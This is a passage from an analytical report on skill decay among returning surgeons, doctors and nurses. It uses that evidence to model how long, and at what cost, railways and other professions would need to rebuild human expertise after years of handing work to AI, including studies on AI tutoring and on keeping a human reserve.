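So the trainees stopped improving but didn't get worse on either examination, a milder effect than any of the three meta-analyses would predict for two years. They may have kept reading, or revised before each test. They had also scored higher than their colleagues before they left, so finishing level with them could hide a small lasting loss. The more useful finding for a railway is that they made no progress for a year after their return, which suggests that people can need a long time back at work before they improve on their old level.

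#### Army surgeons and simulators

US Army surgeons sent abroad may spend months without doing their usual operations. Deering, Kavanagh and colleagues (2016), in *Objective Evaluation of the Effects of Deployment on Laparoscopic Skills*, tested general surgeons and obstetrician-gynaecologists on a keyhole-surgery simulator before and after deployment. Their performance on basic tasks and procedures didn't decline, but they felt less prepared for advanced procedures and for complications.

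Both findings could be true, because the simulator tested only the basics. The result also comes from 15 people. The researchers invited 121, 35 agreed, and 29 took the first test, so those who had lost confidence could easily have skipped the second.

Other simulator studies found losses over much shorter gaps. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 papers. In one of them, 16 urologists took longer on a robotic-surgery simulator after six weeks off, and their instruments collided more often. Their aim also got worse, more so among trainees than experts.

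Surgeons' expertise did less to protect skills they had only just learned. Six consultant orthopaedic surgeons practised a shoulder repair on a model in four sessions, one to two weeks apart, and improved. Six months later, they had kept no significant part of the improvement. A planner who returns to unfamiliar software may have the same trouble, even if her old knowledge of the network comes back quickly. She would need to use the new tools regularly from the start, not just attend a short course before her first day.

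#### Half the operations for 27 months

Between March 2020 and May 2022, Polish hospitals did few planned operations other than cancer surgery. At one university department in Warsaw, the number of keyhole gallbladder removals fell by more than half. *Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Olszewska, Guzel and colleagues, 2024) compared the nine months before this period with the nine months after it. The same teams operated in both.

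The average operation took 102.4 minutes before the pandemic and 119.9 minutes after. Complications during surgery rose from 43% of patients to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications after surgery fell slightly. The specialists, who had each done more than 500 operations, slowed from 96 minutes to 113, about as long as trainees had taken before the pandemic.

Changes in the operations explain little of the delay. Surgeons recorded a difficult gallbladder in 70% of patients before and 47% after. Trainees led a larger share of the later operations, but if everyone had worked at their earlier speeds, this would have added only about 1.4 of the 17.5 extra minutes. Surgeons may have been more cautious instead of less able, as Olszewska and colleagues recognise, and new hospital procedures could also have slowed everyone down. The study didn't follow the surgeons month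 by month, so it can't show how soon they recovered.

#### Measured skill and self-rating

Many studies rely on surgeons' own estimates of how much skill they have lost, without testing it. The table separates these estimates from test results. The two rows based only on surveys also come from the review by de Andres Crespo and colleagues.

| Group | Break | Measured | Self-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
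| 15 US Army doctors | One deployment | No decline on basic tasks | Less prepared for advanced work |
| 16 urologists | Six weeks | Slower and less accurate | Less skilled |
| Toronto trainees | Two years or more | Examination scores level, then caught up | – |
| Warsaw teams | 27 months of reduced surgery | 17% slower, no significant rise in complications | – |
| 19 California trainees and graduates | At least a year of research | – | 63% noticed a decline |
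| 232 UK eye surgeons | At least eight weeks | – | 29% had difficulties on their return |

Doctors' ratings of their own skills carry some information. Tatel cites a study of military doctors returning from deployment, who were more confident in procedures they had encountered more often while away (a correlation of 0.64). The review *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training* describes an experiment in which surgical trainees repaired a piece of cow's bowel with an assistant. Those who thought they had lost less skill gave the assistant more instructions, which the researchers took as a sign of leadership.

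But people are bad at judging how much they need to learn. *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* cites research that found the doctors who needed to learn the most were the worst at judging their needs. The soldiers recalled in 1991 judged accurately how much skill they had lost, but they had been away only about a year. A railway should therefore test its former planners as well as ask them what they have forgotten.

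### Nurses and the recall of 2020

British nurses must practise for at least 450 hours every three years to renew their registration. Those who fall short and let it lapse can take a return-to-practice course, which combines study with a supervised placement, or sit the test of competence that the regulator gives to nurses who trained abroad. The test lets nurses who have kept their skills skip the course, whereas a fixed number of hours would require the same retraining of everyone.

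The Health and Care Professions Council, which registers British paramedics, physiotherapists and radiographers, has long asked returners for fixed amounts of updating: none after less than two years away, 30 days after two to five years, and 60 days after more than five. Up to half of this can be private study. Someone who has been away for six years therefore needs the same 60 days as someone who has been away for 25. That is 12 working weeks, while a degree usually takes three years. This limit implies that losses level off, as they did in Bahrick's curve, but it was an administrative decision and not based on measuring skill loss.

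In March 2020, Britain set these requirements aside. The doctors' regulator gave temporary registration to nearly 12,000 doctors who had left within the previous three years, and the nurses' regulator opened a temporary register to nurses who had left in the same period. Neither regulator tested them first, so the recall produced no scores to compare with CPEP's. It showed that a regulator can remove the legal obstacles in days. Hospitals then had to check, place and supervise the volunteers, many of whom never worked a shift.

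US boards can also waive their rules in a public health emergency. FSMB advises boards to verify credentials quickly and to require the usual reentry process from anyone who wants to keep practicing afterwards. It also recommends telling doctors about Provider Bridge, an online service where volunteers can register before an emergency. A railway could keep a similar list of former planners, with their phone numbers and the parts of the network they knew.

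### What a return costs

Course fees are the most visible cost of bringing a doctor or nurse back, but probably not the largest. The employer or the returner also loses output while she waits for permission to work and while she works slowly after that, and her supervisor loses time.

To compare these costs with those of a newcomer, count them in weeks of one doctor's full-time work. The following figures are assumptions, except for the lengths of medical school and the shortest US residencies, which are four years and three:

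- A returner waits 13 weeks for a licence and a supervisor.
- A returner with moderate needs then works for 26 weeks at 60% of normal output, while a trainee in a residency works at 50%.
- Supervision takes four hours out of a 40-hour week.
- Returners are 54, the average age in the CPEP study. Newcomers finish training at 30, and everyone retires at 65.

| Weeks of work lost | Returner, moderate needs | Returner who needs a residency | Newcomer |
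|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Medical school | 0 | 0 | 208 |
| Reduced output | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| Supervisor's time | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 26 | 107 | 302 |
| Years of practice afterwards | 11 | 8 | 35 |
| Weeks lost per year of practice | 2.4 | 13 | 8.6 |

Retraining a returning doctor with moderate needs costs about a twelfth as much as training a new one. Per year of later work, the fraction rises to a little over a quarter, because the returning doctor will retire sooner. A returning doctor who needs a residency costs more per year of work than a new doctor, so a hospital with a limited number of training posts would do better to give them to new graduates. Only four of CPEP's 62 doctors needed a residency.

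If a doctor's week of work is worth $6,000, fees of $20,000 would add the equivalent of about three weeks' work to a doctor's return. Four years of tuition at a US medical school often costs more than $200,000, or about 33 weeks' work, so including fees doesn't change the ranking.

The 13-week wait accounts for half of the ordinary returner's cost, and a regulator could shorten it without any extra teaching. Finding supervisors is harder. If a railway recalled 40 planners and each needed four hours of supervision a week, it would need 160 hours a week, or the full working time of four planners who had never left the job.

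## How long people would need to take back a function from AI

If AI had done a job for 10 years, people would probably need about four and a half years to take it back completely. After 20 years they would need more than eight, and after about 36 years nobody would be left who could teach a full course before retiring. These figures are for a profession that takes four years to learn and in which half of the former experts agree to return. A small part of the service could restart within about five months.

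### Published estimates

Park and colleagues claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate of how long people would need to take back a function from AI. Their own sensitivity analysis gives far shorter times. They varied ε, the allowance for learning from nothing. Recovery took 28 units of time when ε was 0.25, which represents a person who still has some of the skill, and 77.8 units when it was 0.01, which represents an institution that has lost it. Even if a unit were a year, recovery would take less than a century.

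They sensibly recommend keeping up training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, but nobody in their model has to be taught. In the simulations, newcomers replace 2% of the population at each step and start with the average capability of everyone else.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest real case, a Finnish accounting firm of almost 1,000 employees that gave up its software in 2015. Its accountants then had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. In interviews that began in November 2016, they still thought mistakes were likely. Only two of the firm's interviewees worked directly on fixed assets, so the case shows what relearning is like for a few people who never left, but not how a profession rebuilds after most of its members have gone.

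*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, warns managers not to assume that human ability will return by itself once the system is gone. It lists a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and lower confidence in human decisions as likely obstacles. The calculation below focuses on the staff shortage because it is the easiest to count.

### The inputs

Suppose a country's railways need 10,000 planners, hand all timetabling to AI on one day, and train no new planners after that. The table lists what the estimate depends on.

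| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planners needed (N) | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Years since handover (t) | 2 to 40 | Varied |
| Share of former planners still under 65 | 1 − t ÷ 40 | Follows if ages at handover were spread evenly from 25 to 65 |
| Share of those who return (w) | Half | Assumption |
| Length of newcomer training (C) | 4 years | Assumption |
| Refresher time (r) | A tenth of C, about 5 months | Assumption, within the range of the soldiers' and pilots' refreshers |
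| Newcomers each planner can teach at once (k) | 2 | Assumption |
| Teaching time per newcomer | A quarter of the planner's week | Assumption |
| Change in the work since handover | None | Assumption, relaxed below |

The share of former workers who would return is mostly a guess. Most of the soldiers recalled in 1991 reported, but they were under orders, while a railway has to persuade people who may have better jobs.

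The refresher time assumes that most former planners still have much of their skill, as most of the returning doctors seemed to after an average of eight years away.

#### Decay first, retirement later

Skill decay matters most in the first few years, and retirement matters more after that. The time a refresher takes probably grows early and then levels off, as forgetting did in Bahrick's curve for school Spanish. Retirement removes another 250 planners every year, and each replacement needs four years of training, ten times as long as a refresher.

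Suppose for a moment that every former planner under 65 comes back. After two years, 9,500 of them need refreshers, which take 3,800 person-years in total (9,500 × 0.4). Training 500 newcomers to replace the retired takes 2,000. After ten years, the refreshers take 3,000 person-years and the newcomers 10,000. The two are equal when

0.4 × (10,000 − 250t) = 4 × 250t

which gives t ≈ 3.6 years. From then on, most of the training goes to people who have never done the job. Reluctance moves that point earlier, because a former planner who refuses to return has to be replaced just like one who has retired.

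The planners who remain will also have had less experience at handover as time passes. Those still under 65 after 20 years were between 25 and 45 at handover, so if they all started at 25, they had worked as planners for ten years on average. After 30 years, that average falls to five. The combat engineers who had served a full tour relearned more than those who had only done initial training, so the last planners able to teach are likely to be among the weakest teachers.

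### Ten thousand planners

The number of planners who return is

R = wN × (1 − t ÷ 40)

Each course can multiply the number of qualified planners by up to 1 + k, since everyone who is qualified takes k newcomers. The railway needs n courses, where n is the smallest whole number for which

R × (1 + k)^n ≥ N

and the time to full service is

r + n × C

After 20 years, for example, R is 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 2,500. One course brings the total to 7,500, which is too few, so the railway needs a second course. Reaching full service therefore takes 0.4 + 2 × 4 = 8.4 years.

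| Years since handover | Under 65 | Return | Newcomers needed | Places on first course | Time to full service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,500 | 4,750 | 5,250 | 9,500 | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 8,750 | 4,375 | 5,625 | 8,750 | 4.4 years |
| 10 | 7,500 | 3,750 | 6,250 | 7,500 | 4.4 years |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 8.4 years |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | No teachers |

The time needed to restore full service stays the same for the first decade after handover because the returning planners can teach everyone the railway needs in a single course. One course is no longer enough once returning planners can fill fewer than a third of the posts, which happens a little over 13 years after handover. Waiting from year two to year ten therefore adds little to the time needed, but waiting from year ten to year 20 adds four years.

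#### When a reduced service could start

The returning planners can run part of the service as soon as they finish their refreshers, but they also spend some of their time teaching newcomers. After ten years, 3,750 planners return and teach 6,250 newcomers, which takes the equivalent of about 1,560 planners working full time. The remaining 2,190 or so could provide 22% of a full service.

By the same arithmetic, the share is 34% after two years, 30% after five and 13% after 20. In the 20-year case it rises to 69% when the first course finishes. These shares are slightly too low if trainees do useful work in their later years, as medical residents do.

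A railway could run more trains at the start by teaching fewer newcomers, but it would take longer to reach full service. If the planners who return after ten years did no teaching, they could cover 38% of the work at first, and that share would shrink every year as they retired.

#### Willingness, teachers and course length

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It shows the years of courses needed, without the refresher.

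| Assumption changed | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Everyone returns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A quarter return | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A tenth return | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Each planner teaches one newcomer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Each planner teaches four newcomers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Course takes two years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Course takes eight years | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If only a tenth of former planners return, a railway that acts after two years is no better off than one that acts after 20, so making them a good offer could save more time than acting early. Planners' willingness to return matters even more for the reduced service. If everyone returned after two years, the railway could run 94% of its timetabling within five months.

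The formula ignores people who retire while a course is running. If people took on only newcomers they could finish training before they retired, three entries would rise by one course. The 20-year figures for a quarter returning and for one newcomer each would both become 12 years, and the ten-year figure for an eight-year course would become 16. In the basic example after ten years, the railway would end its first course with 9,750 planners instead of 10,000. After 30 years, the formula gives two courses, but the railway would need three.

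Retirements also make teaching impossible sooner. After 36 years the youngest former planner is 61 and can just finish teaching a four-year course before she turns 65. Pensioners could teach later than that. If half of those aged 65 to 75 were willing and able to teach after 40 years, 1,250 people could restart the profession, and the railway would be fully staffed after about 12 years of courses. However, none of them would have drawn up a timetable in 40 years, and Hill's typing is nearly the only evidence of relearning after so long.

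Some newcomers will fail or leave. If a fifth of them do, the first course after ten years produces at most 6,000 planners, 250 fewer than needed.

#### When the work has changed

Former planners will also have to learn whatever is new. Let c be the share of the work that has changed since handover. If a returning planner relearns the old part in a tenth of the original time and learns the new part at a newcomer's pace, her refresher takes

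r = C × (0.1 × (1 − c) + c)

The railway would have to wait 0.4 years before its first trains ran to a human timetable if the work had not changed, 1.1 years if a fifth of it had changed, and 2.2 years if half had changed. Somebody would also have to teach the new part of the work, which no human planner has ever done.

#### When the clock starts

The estimate assumes that railways train planners normally until the handover, but they may stop hiring beginners earlier. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that use AI for beginners' work save money now but cut off the supply of experienced staff later. It contrasts this with earlier automation, such as cash machines and office software, which often removed certain tasks but left people other ways into the occupation.

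*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model. When a technology does the work of juniors and makes experts more productive, everyone gains as long as the number of experts stays fixed. But if the technology also keeps juniors away from the best mentors, it reduces the future supply of the expertise it depends on. The paper cites several early studies in which junior workers in AI-exposed occupations fared worse than others, but these show only that fewer juniors are being hired and do not yet show that experts are running out.

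In the example, a railway that stopped training planners ten years before AI took over is already at the ten-year mark in the table at the handover. Ten years later, it needs 8.4 years to recover, instead of the 4.4 it would need if it had trained planners until the handover. The date the last newcomer qualified is therefore more useful to a regulator than the date of the handover.

### Pilots, endoscopists and reactor operators

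The same formula applies to other occupations with a different course length. US rules normally require 1,500 hours of flying before a pilot can work for an airline, which takes three years at 500 hours a year. A US doctor who has qualified in internal medicine trains for another three years to become a gastroenterologist, the specialist who does most colonoscopies. For reactor operators, the table uses two years, the upper end of the usual range.

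The other assumptions are the same as for the planners, and retirements during courses are counted.

| Occupation | Course | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Last year in which a former expert could teach a full course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | 3 years | 3 | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| Colonoscopy | 3 years | 3 | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| Reactor operation | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 38 |

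The colonoscopy figures assume that there are still plenty of doctors trained in internal medicine. If AI had replaced them too, newcomers would have to start with medical school and train for ten years in total. Ten years after the handover, the returning specialists could train a first class big enough to fill only three-quarters of the posts, and full service would take 20 years. The time needed to take back a function therefore depends partly on whether people still work in related professions.

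Airlines and power stations can probably train more than the assumed two newcomers per teacher, because they can use classrooms and simulators. If each expert could teach four, one course would be enough even after 20 years. An airline can also provide a useful service with fewer staff by flying fewer routes. A reactor can't run with a third of its control-room crew, but a country with a third of the crews it needs could restart a third of its reactors.

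These figures are years of training only and leave out any time spent waiting for licences.

### Whether AI could teach the newcomers

When teachers are scarce, a railway might use AI for some of the teaching. A regulator could forbid AI from drawing up timetables and still allow it to explain train conflicts to students. If AI help let each planner teach four newcomers instead of two, the 20-year case would need one course instead of two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people learn when they practise with AI help.

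#### Engineers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with it, and half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, that asked them to find errors, read code and explain concepts.

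The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also reports a gap of 17%, but gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, so one of the figures may be slightly wrong. The difference had an effect size of 0.74 and was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

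The largest gap was in finding errors. Programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to spot them. This is worrying for the railway, because planners spend much of their time finding errors in timetables.

The assistant did little harm to people who used it to understand the work. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

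| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
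| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own pattern. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have scored well with any tool. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not what they would remember a year later.

#### Two tutors in Turkish schools

Bastani and colleagues avoided self-selection by building two tools and assigning students to them. Their experiment covered nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with a chat tool similar to ChatGPT. Another used a version designed with input from teachers to give hints instead of answers. A third had only its usual resources, such as the textbook.

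Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that students who had practised with an ordinary chat tool scored 17% lower once it was taken away than students who had never had one. They think the students had used it as a "crutch". A version that gave hints largely removed the harm. Careful design can therefore protect learning, but avoiding harm is a lower standard than improving on a textbook and a teacher.

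#### Trials that disagree

Other trials have found benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could exaggerate the benefit.

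*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, describes what appears to be the same experiment, by Contractor and Reyes. It had 211 participants and found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. The overview also covers trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it (d of about −0.42), mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much the writers learned.

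The disagreement seems to depend largely on whether AI did the work or explained it. Making AI help expensive may lead people to do more themselves. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scoring rate rose between the first and last phases by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when asking for help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. The evidence for a difference between cheap help and none was weak (one-sided p < 0.10).

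All of these trials lasted hours or a few sessions, and nobody has trained half of a profession with AI and the other half without it. If the railway started retraining twenty years after handover, it would need eight years to restore full service with human teachers. AI tutors would cut this to five years if they doubled the number of newcomers each planner could teach but made the course a quarter longer. Ten years after handover, human teachers could train everyone in one course, so the same tutors would only delay full service by a year. AI teaching is therefore worth the risk mainly when there are too few teachers.

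#### Errors nobody can check

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a learner never acquires a skill she should have, and "mis-skilling", in which she learns a flawed version that looks like the real skill. Refresher training helps a deskilled planner but not a newcomer who never learned to plan.

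Mis-skilling is the greater danger after 40 years, when AI might be the only teacher left. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses worse than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. If a railway had no experienced human planners left to compare newcomers with, it would have to judge the newcomers by the AI system's standards or by how the trains ran.

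### Keeping a reserve in practice

A railway could avoid much of the wait by having some planners do part of the work by hand from the start. This would lower output, but it would keep those planners able to take over and teach if necessary.

#### Why a company would keep too few

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, built an economic model of this choice. A company decides how much of a task to route through a worker who performs worse than the AI system. More involvement lowers output now but keeps up the skill that the company needs when AI fails. The share of the work that a worker must be involved in to keep her skill level steady is

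involvement needed = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI system fails in a given period, γ is how fast an idle worker loses skill, and φ is how fast an involved one learns. In one of their examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the worker must be involved in 57% of the work. If it fails 10% of the time, she must be involved in 86%, and if it fails 1% of the time, 98%. Failures give her practice at working alone, and she gets less of it when the system is more reliable.

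The company's reason to pay for her practice shrinks at the same time, because it will rarely need her. In the version of the model with a single company, it aims for a level of skill s at which

marginal wage at s = λR × (π₂ − δ ÷ (β(φπ₁ + γ)))

The left side is the extra pay for a small increase in skill. On the right, λR is the revenue from a full workload, π₁ and π₂ are the chances of failure now and in the next period, δ is how strongly involvement pulls output towards the worker's own level, and β is the weight the company gives to the future. With the example's values, the right side is 3.65 × (0.35 − 0.10) ≈ 0.91, and the company aims for a skill of about 0.25, while the AI system's level is 0.5.

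If the expected chance of failure were 30% instead of 35%, the target would fall to about 0.08. Every worker covered by the model would stay above that level even without practice, so the company would keep nobody in practice. These values are illustrative, and few railways would hand timetabling to a system that fails a third of the time. But they show that a small improvement in AI can remove a company's incentive to keep a reserve.

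The company also trains the wrong people for a railway that might one day have to rebuild its workforce. It spends most on training its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and earn low wages, and it stops once they are just good enough to cover for AI. A reserve that has to teach 10,000 newcomers needs much more skilled people.

When companies compete for workers who can change jobs, workers prefer employers who build up their skill, so companies may invest most in highly skilled workers. But workers can take their skill to a rival, so if they care little about building skill when they choose an employer, companies invest less than they would without competition.

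Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. The first is that a worker who matches the AI system never loses any skill, however idle she is, which contradicts nearly all the research on skill decay. The second is that she practises working alone only when the system really fails. A railway could switch its AI off on purpose, as airlines do with engines in a simulator, so it wouldn't have to involve workers more as the system improved.

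#### What a reserve costs

Singh and colleagues give no costs for a real profession, but the railway example allows a rough comparison in person-years. If a planner in the reserve spends one day a week drawing up timetables by hand that nobody uses, that takes 0.2 of a working year. One member in 40 retires each year and needs a successor who trains for four years, which adds 0.1. Teaching the successor adds 0.025. Each place in the reserve therefore requires 0.325 person-years a year.

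The next table shows what reserves of different sizes would buy 40 years after the handover, when every other former planner has passed 65.

| Planners in reserve | Cost per year, in person-years | Years of courses to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No teachers |
| 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 400 | 130 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 390 | 8 |
| 3,400 | 1,105 | 4 |

The first hundred planners bring by far the most benefit for the time they take. They take up the working time of 33 people, and without them the railways could not rebuild at all. Going from 100 to 3,400 planners takes the working time of over 1,000 more people and shortens the rebuilding by 16 years.

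A large reserve is justified only if a long interruption would do enough damage. If the railways took timetabling back after 20 years, they would need 8.4 years to restore full service without a reserve and four years with a reserve of 3,400 planners. In the four-year case, teaching begins at once and half of the other former planners under 65 join in after their refreshers. The table counts each year of a missing planner's work as one person-year and leaves out retirements during the courses.

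| Person-years | No reserve | Reserve of 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' time in training | 30,000 | 19,800 |
| Planning work not done | 51,500 | 25,400 |
| Cost of the reserve over 20 years | 0 | 22,100 |
| Total | 81,500 | 67,300 |

The reserve reduces the total labor needed if the railways are certain to use it. It saves about 36,300 person-years if they take the work back and uses 22,100 whether they do or not, so on average it saves more than it uses only if the chance of taking the work back is above about 61%. That threshold is much lower if missing timetables stop trains. If each missing year of planning work causes a loss of ten times a planner's own output, the threshold is about 8%.

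The result also depends on how much practice keeps a planner competent, and the evidence on that varies widely. British nurses must practise for an average of 150 hours a year to stay registered, about a twelfth of a full-time working year. At that rate, the break-even chance drops from 61% to about 39%. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who do 40% of their tasks without AI keep only about half of their full capability. If planners needed to practise for half of every week, the reserve would take 42,500 person-years over 20 years, more than it would save, unless an interruption costs the railways much more than the planners' own work is worth.
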